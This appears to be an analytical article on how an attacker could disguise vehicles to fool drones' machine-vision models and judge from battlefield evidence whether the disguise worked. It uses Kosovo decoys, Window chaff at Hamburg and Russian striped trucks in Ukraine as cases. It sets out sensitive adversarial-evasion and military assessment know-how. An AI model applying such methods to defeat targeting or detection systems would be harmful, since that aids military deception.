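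It would take quite a few captured drones to establish that most of a fleet carries the same model version. If two randomly chosen drones carry the same version, up to 78 percent of the fleet could still carry something else, at the 95 percent confidence level used earlier for the decal tests. Ten matching drones lower that limit to 26 percent. Recovered drones are also not a random sample, because they are the ones that failed to explode, ran out of fuel or flew within reach of air defences. Experimental versions may well fail more often than established ones.

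The specialists whom The Kyiv Independent visited look for signs that a drone is experimental. An improvised attachment suggests a trial, while an airframe designed to hold the part suggests regular production. Some drones have "E" or "EE" on their tail fins, which the researchers take to mean "experiment". These clues help the specialists judge whether a component is likely to spread, but not when. The Geran-3 that landed in the sand had a jet engine, a camera and a modem for relaying signals through other drones. The institution had it in 2025 but could not tell from one aircraft whether this equipment would appear in large numbers, as it did in the summer of 2026. Software is even harder to judge, because two versions of a model can run on identical hardware with no difference an investigator could see from outside.

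### Encryption, erased markings and traps

A drone's owner can make each stage of the investigation harder. Encrypted storage would have kept the Zaporizhzhia investigators from opening the terrain images and code. But a drone that flies without an operator has to decrypt its own model when it starts, so an intact drone may still run even if nobody can copy its files. The attacker could then show its camera pictures and try to observe how the drone responds. That would be slower than reading scores from a copied model, and it might reveal only whether the drone had locked on to something.

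Erased markings are a smaller obstacle. The Kyiv Independent's reporters saw antenna chips with their markings scratched off, which the researchers interpreted as an attempt to hide the supply of American and European electronics. A chip without markings can still be identified, but this may require special equipment. Some components are almost impossible to understand without proprietary information that manufacturers often won't share. Reconstructing a piece of Russian technology can take months or even years. This is barely a problem for an ordinary Jetson, because Nvidia publishes extensive documentation for developers.

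A drone that lands intact may still have a live warhead, and its owner could have added a device that explodes when someone opens it. Malicious code on the drone's computer could damage or spy on the machines that investigators connect to it, which is a reason to copy the storage and study the copy on an isolated computer. The accounts of the Zaporizhzhia drones mention no booby traps or malware.

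An owner could also plant a misleading model for the enemy to find. Russian engineers expect Ukrainians to examine their work. On the intact Geran-3, someone had written "greetings to Serhii from the engineers" in white marker, which the researchers believe was meant for Beskrestnov. But a drone running a misleading model would recognise targets badly or look for the wrong ones, and the owner couldn't choose which drones the enemy would recover. Keeping an unused decoy file beside the real model would leave the drone's targeting unaffected, but an attacker could identify the decoy by checking which file the drone's code loads.

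### Four to six months against two or three

The researchers at the Ukrainian institution estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can introduce further modifications after two or three. At that pace, Russia would make one to three changes before the countermeasure was ready. By these estimates, if work on a countermeasure to the Molniya's software began in July 2026, it would be ready between November and January, but the July version of the software might be out of date by September or October.

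The risk can be put more generally. Suppose the owner replaces its model every $T$ months, and the attacker captures a drone at a random point in that cycle and takes $t$ months to produce a disguise. The chance that the captured version is still current when the disguise is ready is

$$1 - \frac{t}{T}$$

as long as $t$ is smaller than $T$, and zero otherwise. With $T$ at 2.5 months, an attacker who needs two weeks has about an 80 percent chance, one who needs two months has 20 percent, and one who needs four months has none.

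This is probably too pessimistic for some disguises. The institution's estimate covers countermeasures to drones in general, and its researchers work on navigation and radio equipment as well as cameras. Once an attacker has a running model, testing paint or netting could take much less than four months. Many modifications to drones also leave the recognition model unchanged. The newest component on the researchers' table was a magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field and may help a drone navigate when satellite signals are jammed, but would not affect whether a model recognised a truck. However, an owner can retrain the model and copy it to new drones without altering any hardware, so a captured model could go out of date faster than the estimate implies.

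A captured model is still somewhat useful to an attacker after the owner replaces it. If the owner retrains from the existing weights, the old and new versions will probably share many weaknesses, and the captured model will be a better surrogate than anything the attacker could build from its own pictures. The size of this advantage would depend on how much the owner changed. It may be modest, since knowing the target's architecture and training data added only 8 points to the damage in RAND's test on small photographs.

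A captured drone could also provide one kind of outcome feedback. If it logged its detections, a surviving log might show whether the model had recognised the disguised objects it flew over before it crashed. The accounts of the Zaporizhzhia drones mention no such log, and even a complete one would cover only the last flight of one drone. If Ukraine has a working copy of the July model, it can query that version as often as it likes. But it can't learn from the copy which version the next Molniya carries, or whether a cover is the reason that drone misses a propane tank.

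## Judging from the battlefield whether an attack worked

Tests on a captured copy give exact scores for a version of the model that may already be out of service. An attacker can get evidence about the version now in the air only by watching what happens to its own vehicles. Armies have a standard procedure for judging the results of attacks, called battle damage assessment, but they developed it for bombs and shells.

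### An effect that leaves no damage

US military doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three stages. Analysts first estimate the physical damage to an object, such as a hole in a radar's antenna. They then estimate the functional damage, meaning how well the radar still works and how long a repair would take. A radar without electricity is out of action even if its antenna is intact. Finally, they judge the effect on the wider system. Losing one radar may open a gap in an air-defence network, or change nothing because neighbouring radars cover the same sky. In Chen's account of the cycle, commanders then decide whether to strike again or plan a different attack.

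Analysts usually begin with visible damage, and fooling a model causes none. When a drone fails to recognise a truck painted to fool it, the drone's camera, computer and weights are unchanged. The functional effect happens inside the computer and lasts only while the truck is in view. The same model may recognise an ordinary truck a second later, whereas a wrecked radar stays useless until someone repairs it. Effects on the wider system, such as more supplies getting through, show up only over weeks, and many other things also influence them.

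Unlike most people who assess damage, the attacker owns the targeted vehicles, so its soldiers can walk up to a truck and see whether a drone has hit it. They know the physical result almost perfectly but not the cause. When the disguise works, they may have nothing to inspect, because the drone flies on and the crew may never learn that it came.

Chen adds that a perturbation could mislead software the owner uses to assess its own strikes. The owner might then attack a wreck again, or leave a damaged truck alone, believing it was destroyed. So even a second strike on the same truck, or the lack of one, is hard to interpret.

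### How much one spared truck proves

If a painted truck drives to the front and back undamaged, the paint may have fooled a drone's model, but the truck could also have survived for other reasons. Jamming may have cut a pilot's control link, or a drone may have recognised the truck and missed it in a gust of wind. A pilot may have seen the truck clearly and saved the drone for a tank, or the enemy may have had no drone over that road.

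The crew can check some of these explanations. It can look in its own side's jamming logs to see whether a jammer was on at the time. A fresh crater beside the road suggests that a drone dived and missed, which is evidence that the disguise failed even though the truck survived. But if a pilot decided to wait for a better target, there is usually no trace for the crew to find.

Bayes' rule shows how little a single survival should change the attacker's mind. Suppose that earlier trials have left the attacker thinking there is a 30 percent chance that a disguise works. Suppose also that a truck survives an encounter 90 percent of the time if the disguise works and 70 percent of the time if it doesn't. These figures are only illustrative. After one survival, the probability that the disguise works is

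$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 36\%$$

The increase is only 6 points because most trucks survive anyway. Ten independent survivals are much stronger evidence. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, so the odds become

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.7}\right)^{10} \approx 5.3$$

or a probability of about 84 percent. A hit counts for more than a survival. One hit at the start would lower the probability from 30 to 12.5 percent, and the crew would need between four and five survivals to make up for it.

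The starting figure also matters. An attacker whose trials justified only a 10 percent chance would reach 58 percent after the same ten survivals.

The 84 percent depends on the crew knowing the survival rate of undisguised trucks, and on that rate staying at 70 percent. Suppose no drone was looking on a random half of the ten occasions. A truck would then survive 95 percent of the time with a working disguise and 85 percent without one, and ten survivals would justify only about 57 percent confidence that the disguise worked. A crew that didn't know this would still calculate 84 percent.

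The ten encounters also have to be independent. If one enemy unit flew all ten missions on the same afternoon with the same software, one bad camera setting could explain every survival. In the extreme case, the ten encounters would provide no more evidence than one, and the probability would stay at 36 percent. Spreading the encounters over several months would make them more independent, but the owner might change the model during that time, and the survivals would then be evidence about different versions.

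### Comparing disguised and undisguised trucks

The attacker can disguise some trucks, leave others plain and compare how often drones hit each group, rather than guess the survival rate of ordinary trucks. This removes much of the uncertainty about weather, jamming and the number of drones, provided that both groups use the same roads in the same weeks. The attacker should also choose the disguised trucks at random. Commanders would otherwise tend to disguise the trucks with the most dangerous routes, and a useful disguise could appear to attract drones.

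The drawback is the number of engagements required. Suppose drones hit plain trucks in 50 percent of engagements and a disguise lowers this to 35 percent. The attacker accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, in either direction, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For hit rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

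engagements, where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two chosen risks. This gives about 170 per group, or 340 in all.

The calculation assumes that every drone uses the model. If human pilots steer half of the drones to impact and the paint has no effect on pilots, the visible fall in the hit rate halves. This roughly quadruples the number of engagements needed, because the formula divides by the square of that fall.

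| Share of drones that use the model | Hit rate, plain trucks | Hit rate, disguised trucks | Engagements needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 35% | About 170 |
| Half | 50% | 42.5% | About 690 |
| A quarter | 50% | 46.25% | About 2,800 |

If investigators could tell from wreckage which drones carried the model, the attacker could exclude the others. If half the drones carried it, the attacker would need about 340 engagements per group, of which 170 would involve the model, instead of 690. But a drone that flies past leaves no wreckage, so the easiest drones to identify would be those the disguise had failed to stop.

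Ukrainian specialists estimate that Russian modifications come every two to three months, so the attacker also has a time limit of about 11 weeks before the next change. To finish in that time, it would need 15 or 16 engagements a week in each group if every drone used the model, and about 63 a week if only half did. A whole army might collect that many if its units recorded every attack in the same way, but a single truck company would not.

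The attacker also has to decide what counts as an engagement. Suppose 100 drones fly within view of plain trucks and another 100 fly within view of trucks disguised with paint. All 100 drones in the first group recognise the trucks and dive, and half of them hit. In the second group only 70 recognise the trucks and dive, and half of those hit. The paint has cut the number of hits from 50 to 35, but a unit that records only dives will find a hit rate of 50 percent in both groups and conclude that the paint does nothing. Its records leave out the 30 drones that didn't dive because of the paint.

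Counting truck journeys avoids this error, but it again includes journeys that met no drone. If one journey in ten meets a drone, the hit rates per journey become 5 and 3.5 percent, and each group needs about 2,800 journeys.

### Why decoys are easier to assess

When a decoy works, its builder can see the enemy strike it. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, The Independent reported, Serb forces protected a strategic bridge by building a fake one out of polyethylene sheeting 300 metres away. NATO "destroyed" the fake many times over. Each strike showed the Serbs that NATO had mistaken it for a real bridge, so they knew it was worth rebuilding. They also made fake tanks from black logs on old lorry wheels, which took many more hits than the real ones. Pilots and analysts made these errors without any neural network, but an army setting out decoys for a drone could learn from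 strikes in the same way.

An army can tell at once that a decoy tank fooled the enemy, because it finds the decoy wrecked. It may never be able to confirm that camouflage worked, because a tank the enemy failed to spot looks just as it did the day before. An army that judges its methods by visible results could therefore spend too much on decoys and too little on camouflage.

An undamaged decoy is still as ambiguous as an undamaged truck, and a hit on a decoy doesn't show whether a model or a person chose the target. Even if a decoy fools a drone's model, that doesn't show that paint would hide a real truck, because the decoy has to push the model's score above the threshold and the paint has to push it below. A model that classifies logs on wheels as a tank may recognise a painted truck easily.

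In principle, an attacker could test a disguise by putting it on one of two otherwise identical decoys and seeing which one drones struck. If the disguise had no effect and each strike was equally likely to hit either decoy, the probability of ten strikes in a row on the plain one would be about 1 in 1,000. This trial is far smaller than one with 170 engagements per group, mainly because a strike on either decoy shows that a drone was there and was searching for a target. The attacker would have to swap the decoys' positions at random, since a drone might strike the first vehicle it reached. The result would still apply only to decoys realistic enough for the model to classify as targets.

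### The disputed count in Kosovo

NATO, which the Serbs had deceived, had great difficulty working out what it had hit. *Disjointed War*, a RAND history of the campaign, compares three counts of Yugoslav equipment struck in Kosovo. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff released the first on 10 June 1999, as the bombing ended. NATO's military headquarters gave a revised count in September, after sending a team to Kosovo. *Newsweek* published the third in May 2000, using data from weapons specialists who had inspected the sites.

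| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO headquarters, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Part of the gap comes from counting different things. The September team counted a strike as successful if two sources confirmed that an aircraft had released a weapon on what appeared to be a valid target. One source could be the pilot's own report, and the other could be cockpit video or a witness. The target did not have to be destroyed, and an undetected decoy could have counted.

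The Independent breaks down the team's findings on 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The team found 26 destroyed vehicles on the ground and accepted another 67 based on several sources, for the total of 93 in the table. It attributed 19 reports to duplicate claims and nine to decoys, and could not confirm the other 60. A third of the reports therefore remained unresolved, even though the investigators controlled the ground and could interview witnesses. Hansard (2000), the record of the British parliament, lists the 26 wrecks as 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. *Newsweek*'s 14 therefore matches NATO's own count of wrecked tanks, and the dispute was over the 67 vehicles that nobody could find.

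NATO said the Serbs had towed away the equipment it had hit. Brigadier General John Corley, who led the September team, said the team had found extensive evidence of this, and aircrews reported that equipment they had hit one day was gone the next. The weapons specialists found no drag marks. *Disjointed War* also doubts the explanation, because Yugoslav forces had few heavy transporters and would have risked air attack to recover scrap. It suggests that many weapons missed, or did damage that crews could repair on the spot.

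Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) denied that anyone had suppressed a report and said that *Newsweek* had seen only a working draft of one part of the findings. John Barry, who co-wrote the *Newsweek* article, replied in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the investigators had visited virtually every claimed site and found few wrecked vehicles. He also quoted their view that some of the vehicles they did count, including civilian ones, were probably not the tanks and carriers that pilots had reported.

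Serbian figures were lower still. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* quotes General Pavkovic's claim that his army had lost seven tanks, and its reporter saw only a handful of damaged military vehicles on a 400-mile tour. NDU Press (2019), the US National Defense University's publisher, gives the Serbian commander's figure as 13. In its arms-control declarations, Yugoslavia reported 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later. *Disjointed War* treats this decline only as an indication of the trend, because the declarations might be untrue and armies lose tanks for many reasons.

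General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, shifted the argument from physical to functional damage. He said NATO had never believed that it had destroyed even half the equipment, and had succeeded by keeping it hidden and ineffective. The NDU Press article likewise argues that the number of destroyed tanks is the wrong measure. This is reasonable, since a tank under a barn roof can't support an advance. But an army can claim functional damage whenever it finds no physical damage, so the claim needs separate evidence. In Kosovo, much of that evidence was against it. Yugoslav ground forces more than tripled during the campaign and carried out large-scale ethnic cleansing in April with little interference from the air.

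An army assessing its own paint could make a similar argument. If disguised trucks are hit as often as plain ones, the officers responsible might say that the paint delays recognition or makes the enemy waste drones. Either claim could be true, but the officers should say what evidence they would accept for it before they look at the results.

### Hamburg and the enemy's own words

Enemy personnel who know that something has gone wrong may talk about it. On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped strips of aluminium foil, code-named Window and now usually called chaff, to confuse German radar. The RAF had held the technique in reserve for more than a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*. German night fighters depended on ground controllers, who depended on radar, and each bundle of foil looked much like another aircraft to a radar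 operator.

The first evidence came from the British side's own losses. *Operation Gomorrah is launched*, from History.com, reports that 12 of 791 aircraft failed to return, or 1.5 percent. An unsigned history on Weapons and Warfare puts the loss rate over the previous three months at 4.9 percent, which would have meant about 39 aircraft. A drop that large is very unlikely to be luck. One night was enough to reveal it because the raid supplied nearly 800 trials and the effect was large. A truck disguise that cuts hits from 50 to 35 percent would be harder to judge because it has a smaller effect and gets fewer trials at a time.

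Losses alone could not prove that the foil was responsible, but the British could also listen to German radio traffic. West, in *RAF Bomber Command, “Y” Service (B.26 Group)*, describes how radio enthusiasts picked up German air force transmissions during the retreat to Dunkirk in 1940, which led the services to recruit German speakers like her. By 1943 the listeners had years of practice. *R.V. Jones tells of pigeon who delivered detailed and copious intel* (2015), a blog post that quotes the memoir of a scientist in British air intelligence, says that a station at Kingsdown heard night-fighter crews and their controllers growing frustrated. History Learning Site lists some of the reported exchanges without giving their origin. Supposedly, one controller complained that the enemy were "reproducing themselves", and another told a pilot to try without ground control.

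If those words are accurate, they are more direct evidence than the loss figures. A bomber might survive because a fighter ran out of fuel or its pilot got lost, but a controller who reports far too many aircraft on his screen is describing the deception itself. The National Archives in London also holds an intelligence report that reached Churchill on 28 July and mentions metal leaves used to confuse radar, so someone had connected the foil with its purpose within about three days. The report comes from a series of intercepted signals, though the catalogue doesn't identify who sent the original message.

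Secrecy limited who could benefit from this information. Jones wanted to encourage the bomber crews, but he couldn't tell them what the British had learned from Enigma, the German cipher system, without endangering the source. He could, however, circulate an account from a Frenchman who had been inside a German control station, because it compromised nobody. The Frenchman had filled in a questionnaire that the RAF had dropped with a carrier pigeon, and he described a commander who spent the night unable to locate even one of 700 bombers. A truck crew today might likewise keep using a failed disguise because the officers who know it failed can't reveal how they found out.

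The feedback was good partly because Window's effect was conspicuous. It filled screens with aircraft that weren't there, and the people watching those screens had to use a radio to do their jobs. In this respect it was more like a mass of decoys than camouflage. A detector that misses a painted truck gives no sign that anything is wrong. A pilot watching the video might notice the truck and wonder why the software hadn't marked it, but without a pilot, nobody is there to notice and report the miss.

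### How German adaptation confused the evidence

The Germans soon changed their methods. In one, called Wild Boar, fighters gathered over the city under attack and looked for bombers by eye against the light of the raid. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes the radar operator of a crew that shot down two bombers over Berlin in late August as saying that radar had nothing to do with it. On a second Berlin raid eight nights later, German aircraft dropped parachute flares to illuminate the bombers, and the British lost 47 of 622 aircraft (7.6 percent). They lost 6.3 percent on a third raid.

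Window kept confusing the German radars, but within six weeks the Germans had found a way to fight without them, so losses alone made it look as if Window had stopped working. According to the Canadian history, stragglers outside the cloud of foil suffered the most on the second raid. Comparing them with the aircraft inside the cloud gives better evidence than the overall loss rate, because both groups flew on the same night against the same defences. It isn't conclusive, since an aircraft that falls behind may also be slow or damaged.

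Window later lost much of its value. Around the turn of the year, according to Weapons and Warfare, German fighters received the SN-2, a new radar almost immune to it. British losses therefore rose at first because the Germans had worked around the deception, and later because they had overcome it. Diversions and separate routes could draw fighters away from a bomber stream that the foil still hid from radar, but countering the SN-2 required a new jamming method.

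A truck crew could face the same confusion if hits on painted trucks rise. The model's owner may have retrained the model to recognise the paint, in which case the crew needs a new design. Or the owner may have noticed that the model kept missing trucks and gone back to human pilots. The paint would then still fool the model, but a new design would not help because the model would no longer be choosing the targets.

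### Feedback from a present-day enemy

Intercepted video may be the most informative channel. Many drones send video back to a pilot, and anyone with the right receiver can watch it if it isn't encrypted. According to The Kyiv Independent, the modem found on the intact Geran-3 lets a distant operator watch the drone's video and change its target in flight. If the video includes the boxes the software draws around detected objects, an eavesdropper can see directly whether the model has marked a disguised truck. A few clear passes could reveal more than hundreds of engagements recorded only as hits or misses.

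Plain video without rectangles is still useful. It proves that the truck was in view, which rules out one of the main rival explanations for its survival, and it lets the attacker count encounters that never became dives. It also shows the truck through the enemy's own camera, in real weather and from the angles enemy pilots fly, so it would provide better test images for a surrogate than anything filmed in a rehearsal. The feed reveals less about the model when the software starts only after the pilot has found and chosen a target.

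Radio traffic could supply the kind of evidence that Kingsdown collected. If a pilot reports that the lock keeps slipping off a particular truck, an eavesdropper can attribute the miss to the software rather than to a gust of wind. But modern military radios often encrypt speech, and drone crews may sit together and not need to transmit. Pilots may also blame the software for their own errors, so one complaint is weak evidence. Similar complaints from several crews about the same kind of paint would be much stronger evidence.

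Published strike footage is plentiful but badly biased, because armies seldom post their failures. A video of a drone striking a painted truck proves that the paint failed at least once against whatever guided that drone. Finding no such videos is little evidence that the paint works. Counting the videos doesn't show whether the paint helps unless the attacker also knows how many painted and plain trucks were on the road. Even then, an army might prefer to post hits on strange-looking vehicles because more people would watch. Editors may also remove the on-screen markings that would show what the software detected.

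A captured drone pilot may know things that cameras don't record, such as how often target locks fail, which vehicles are hard to target, and whether the unit recently received new software. This information usually arrives late and covers only the flights the pilot saw, and the pilot may lie or try to please the interrogator. Prisoners who only launched autonomous drones may know no more than their captors about what the drones hit.

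Changes in the enemy's equipment offer less direct evidence. The specialists who take Russian weapons apart told The Kyiv Independent that changes inside the drones often reflected the success of Ukrainian defences. They said Russia introduces another technology when it sees a system losing effectiveness. The German move to Wild Boar after Hamburg was likewise a sign that Window had worked.

Engineers also improve weapons for reasons other than a successful attack. Russia often modifies its drones before any countermeasure exists, so a new model version is poor evidence that the last disguise worked. A specific change, such as adding pictures of painted trucks to the training data, would be more convincing, because the owner must have thought the paint was a problem. However, the attacker would then learn that its disguise had worked only when retraining was about to make it ineffective.

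### When the drone transmits nothing

A drone without a radio, like the Molniyas that struck Zaporizhzhia, deprives the attacker of the best of these channels. It sends no video to intercept and has no pilot to overhear or question later about the flight. If no second aircraft films the strike, the owner has no footage to publish and nothing to prompt it to retrain the model, so the attacker also loses the sign that the enemy is adapting.

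Radio silence also makes encounters hard to count, because troops often detect drones by their transmissions. A crew that survives a quiet week can't tell whether ten silent drones passed overhead or none did, and the two cases should lead it to very different conclusions. In the earlier calculation, that uncertainty was the difference between 84 and 57 percent.

The attacker gains a little in return, because a near miss that they manage to observe has fewer possible explanations. Without a control link, nobody can have called off the strike in mid-flight, and jamming can't have interrupted the weapon's control, though it may still have disturbed satellite navigation.

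Microphones, radar or cameras along a road can detect a passing drone even if it sends no radio signals, and film of its path can show whether it turned toward a truck and from how far away. With such records from many passes, the attacker could count encounters properly and compare painted trucks with plain ones. But if a drone flies straight over a painted truck without turning, the attacker can't tell from the film whether the paint fooled the model or trucks weren't on its target list. Sending a plain truck down the same road would help settle that, if someone were willing to take the risk of driving it.

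## Striped trucks, covered tanks and dummy soldiers in Ukraine

Observers of the war in Ukraine have linked at least four disguises to machine vision. Russia is the attacker in three of them, because it wants to fool Ukrainian weapons, and Ukraine is in the fourth.

| Disguise | Attacker | What it probably knew beforehand | What it could see afterwards | Published evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
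| Tyres on bombers, 2023 | Russia | Some Ukrainian weapons compare camera images with stored pictures | Damage to its own parked aircraft | A US official's general remark |
| Striped trucks, 2026 | Russia | The Hornet drone's hardware, and roughly what its training images showed | Burnt trucks, but not the drones that flew past | None |
| Sheeting around propane tanks, 2026 | Ukraine | The target types named in recovered Russian code | Where drones crashed | None |
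| Dummy gun crews, 2026 | Russia | What its own gun crews look like | Damage to the dummies | None |

### Tyres on bombers

A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95MS bomber at Engels air base with old tyres on its wings and fuselage. Newdick (2026) recalls in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that the defence site TWZ suggested the tyres were there to confuse missiles and drones that steer by image matching. These weapons compare their camera picture with a stored picture of the target.

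Even without the weapon's software, Russia could predict that tyres would make the match worse. Suppose the weapon scores the match by correlation, where 1 is perfect, and tyres replace a share $c$ of the matched area with an unrelated pattern of similar brightness and contrast. The score falls to about $1-c$, so tyres over 40 percent of the area would lower it to about 0.6. That would save the bomber only if the weapon requires a higher score, and Russia may not know the weapon's threshold.

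In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick treats this as confirming what the tyres were for, but it is much weaker evidence that they worked, because Moore gave no success rate and named no weapon. Newdick reports no comparison of the damage to aircraft with and without tyres. Russia could make one, but an airfield suffers few attacks, and many of the weapons may steer by satellite navigation alone.

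### Stripes on the supply roads

The painted trucks appeared while Ukraine was attacking Russian supply roads far behind the front. The monitoring group Tochnyi counted 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, according to Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026). The Hornet, a US-made loitering munition, was one of the main weapons. On 30 May, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a KamAZ truck with black and white stripes, according to UNITED24 Media. A day later, www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) described stripes of different widths covering almost the whole vehicle, including the wheels, and said the paint was meant to counter the Hornet's optics.

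Russia probably had a Hornet to examine by then. Lenta.ru mentions a May photograph of one stuck in the roof of a Russian van, and Russian analysts have studied other wrecks. There are no reports that anyone read the Hornet's model. But Lrytas reports that its makers trained it on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment, and a Russian officer could guess that the videos showed many dark green trucks and no striped ones.

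The paint might affect two stages of an attack, the search for a target and the dive. According to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, the operator reportedly selects an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone then dives at it without further help. If the software fails to flag a truck during the search, an operator supervising several drones could overlook it. Newdick thinks the paint was meant for this stage. Once the operator has selected the truck, the paint would have to break the drone's lock on it, and strong contrast may even make the truck easier to follow from frame to frame. A person watching the video will also notice a striped truck sooner than a green one.

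A Russian unit finds burnt trucks but has almost no way to learn which trucks the software flagged or which ones a drone passed over. The Hornet communicates through Starlink satellites, so its video is much harder to intercept than the unencrypted signal of a cheap drone.

### Unfamiliar or optimised

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the model learned from. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from his Radionavigation Lab, describes the underlying weakness as brittleness, in which a model that relies on very specific features can fail when something unexpected covers them.

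This differs from the laboratory attacks described earlier, in which the attacker optimises a perturbation to lower a model's score. An unfamiliar appearance makes the truck unlike the training images, but nothing in the design process ensures that the model will give it a low score. If the model relies mainly on the wheels, the shape of the cab and the shadow on the road, the score may hardly change.

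An optimised design isn't always much better, however. Against one detector in the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the optimised decal did barely better than an ordinary one. Unfamiliar paint also needs no surrogate model, and mistakes in applying it matter less because there is no exact design to reproduce.

In photographs, the Russian paint looks unfamiliar rather than optimised. An optimised pattern would usually be a fixed design, so a paint shop would copy it closely from truck to truck, probably with stencils. Newdick describes at least two quite different styles, and can't tell whether the painters applied white over black or directly over the factory green. But the photographs can't rule out optimisation. An optimiser restricted to two colours and broad bands might produce something that looks hand-drawn, or someone might have painted several patterns freehand, tested them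 on a public detector and kept the best, though no report mentions either.

The naval "dazzle" paint of the First World War is little help in predicting the result. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised it in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading. Crews estimated these from cues such as mast height, Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University explains in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article. A torpedo aimed with a wrong estimate misses, but a drone keeps correcting its course as it approaches, so it doesn't need to work out a truck's heading from the truck's shape.

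How much the paint helps also depends on how narrowly Ukraine trains its models. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not start detecting school buses. A model that recognizes only a narrow range of appearances is safer for civilians but easier to fool with paint. De Cubber expects stripes to affect a detector's performance if they weren't in its training data, but he doesn't know what the Hornet's training data contains.

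The paint may do nothing against a thermal camera. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian research institute, says in the Modern Ghana article that it doesn't change how a vehicle looks in infrared. That is probably true at night, but in strong sunlight black paint heats up more than white, so the stripes might show faintly on a thermal image. The engine would still stand out. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, adds that the result depends on how the drone combines its two kinds of camera and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

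### What each side says about the paint

Three Russian bloggers doubted the paint almost at once, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026). The channel Military Informant thought the paint was unlikely to affect current algorithms but said only practical use would show whether it did. Kirill Fedorov called it useless against a manually controlled drone. Two Majors ran the only test anyone has described, using the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and says they easily identified the truck and also detected the camouflage. It concluded that even the Hornet's "more primitive" machine vision would easily identify the truck.

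That conclusion doesn't follow. The chatbots use very large models trained on a huge variety of pictures, so an odd paint job is less likely to confuse them than to confuse a small detector trained on military vehicles. They could also take as long as they needed to examine an image, whereas a drone has to find a small truck in moving video. If the chatbots had failed, the Hornet might well have failed too, but their success is weak evidence of how the Hornet would perform.

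Ukrainian officers dismissed the paint more firmly. On 3 June, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on Army TV, "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as." UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports the interview but no instance of his regiment hitting a striped truck. He spoke four days after the Defense Express report, so he was mostly predicting.

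Kolesnyk would have had good reason to say this whether or not the paint worked. He could have been trying to get Russia to abandon paint that worked, or truthfully reassuring Ukrainian viewers that it didn't, although in that case he might have preferred to let Russia keep making its trucks conspicuous. His statement is about as likely either way, so it is weak evidence of whether the paint worked. The Russian bloggers' doubts are slightly more credible because they were criticising their own side's idea, but they had no combat results either.

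Russian state media have the opposite interest. The state-owned site InoSMI ran its translation of a National Interest article (2026) under a headline claiming that Ukrainian drones now see worse because of a cunning Russian trick. In the summary below the headline, InoSMI says only that the military has begun painting stripes on its vehicles, and it gives no figures on what drones can see.

Defense Express, which first reported the truck, is also sceptical. It says the paint would probably have only a slight psychological effect on a drone operator, who might not even notice it through a thermal camera. This argument is reasonable, and it relies on how the drones work, not on anyone's account of results. But it applies to an operator who has already spotted the truck, and doesn't address whether the software would have pointed it out to him.

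### From stripes to swirls

RFE/RL notes that recent pictures show a truck with swirls instead of the earlier stripes, and suggests the patterns may already be changing. If Russia changed the design because striped trucks kept getting hit, this would be a rare public example of an attacker learning from outcome feedback.

The dates make that unlikely. Defense Express reported the stripes on 30 May, and Newdick had pictures of both patterns by 1 June. At May's rate of 130 counted strikes, drones would have hit eight or nine logistics vehicles across all the supply roads in those two days, and few of those can have been striped. Detecting even a substantial fall in the hit rate would take about 170 engagements per group, according to the earlier calculation.

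Some striped trucks may have been driving for weeks before anyone posted a picture. Even so, a longer trial would have given Russia results for only one design and no evidence that swirls were better. In Newdick's pictures, the stripes are on KamAZ trucks and the leaf-like swirls are on a Ural, which fits the simpler explanation that two workshops received the same general idea and painted it differently. The Radionavigation Lab still described the trucks as striped in July, with no sign that swirls had replaced stripes.

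Varying patterns blindly can still help a force learn which ones work, provided that someone records each truck's pattern and what happened to the truck. But each added pattern needs its own group of trucks. Under the same assumptions as before, comparing stripes, swirls and plain green would take about 510 engagements instead of the 340 needed for two patterns.

### Retraining, and the missing reports of hits

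Varying the paint could also create problems for the model's owner. Humphreys expects any one design to be effective only briefly, because the owner can retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Russia could then change the paint, and the owner would have to retrain the model again. Paint costs very little, and Newdick cites Moore's concern that programmers could spend inordinate amounts of time on a problem that returns with the next pattern.

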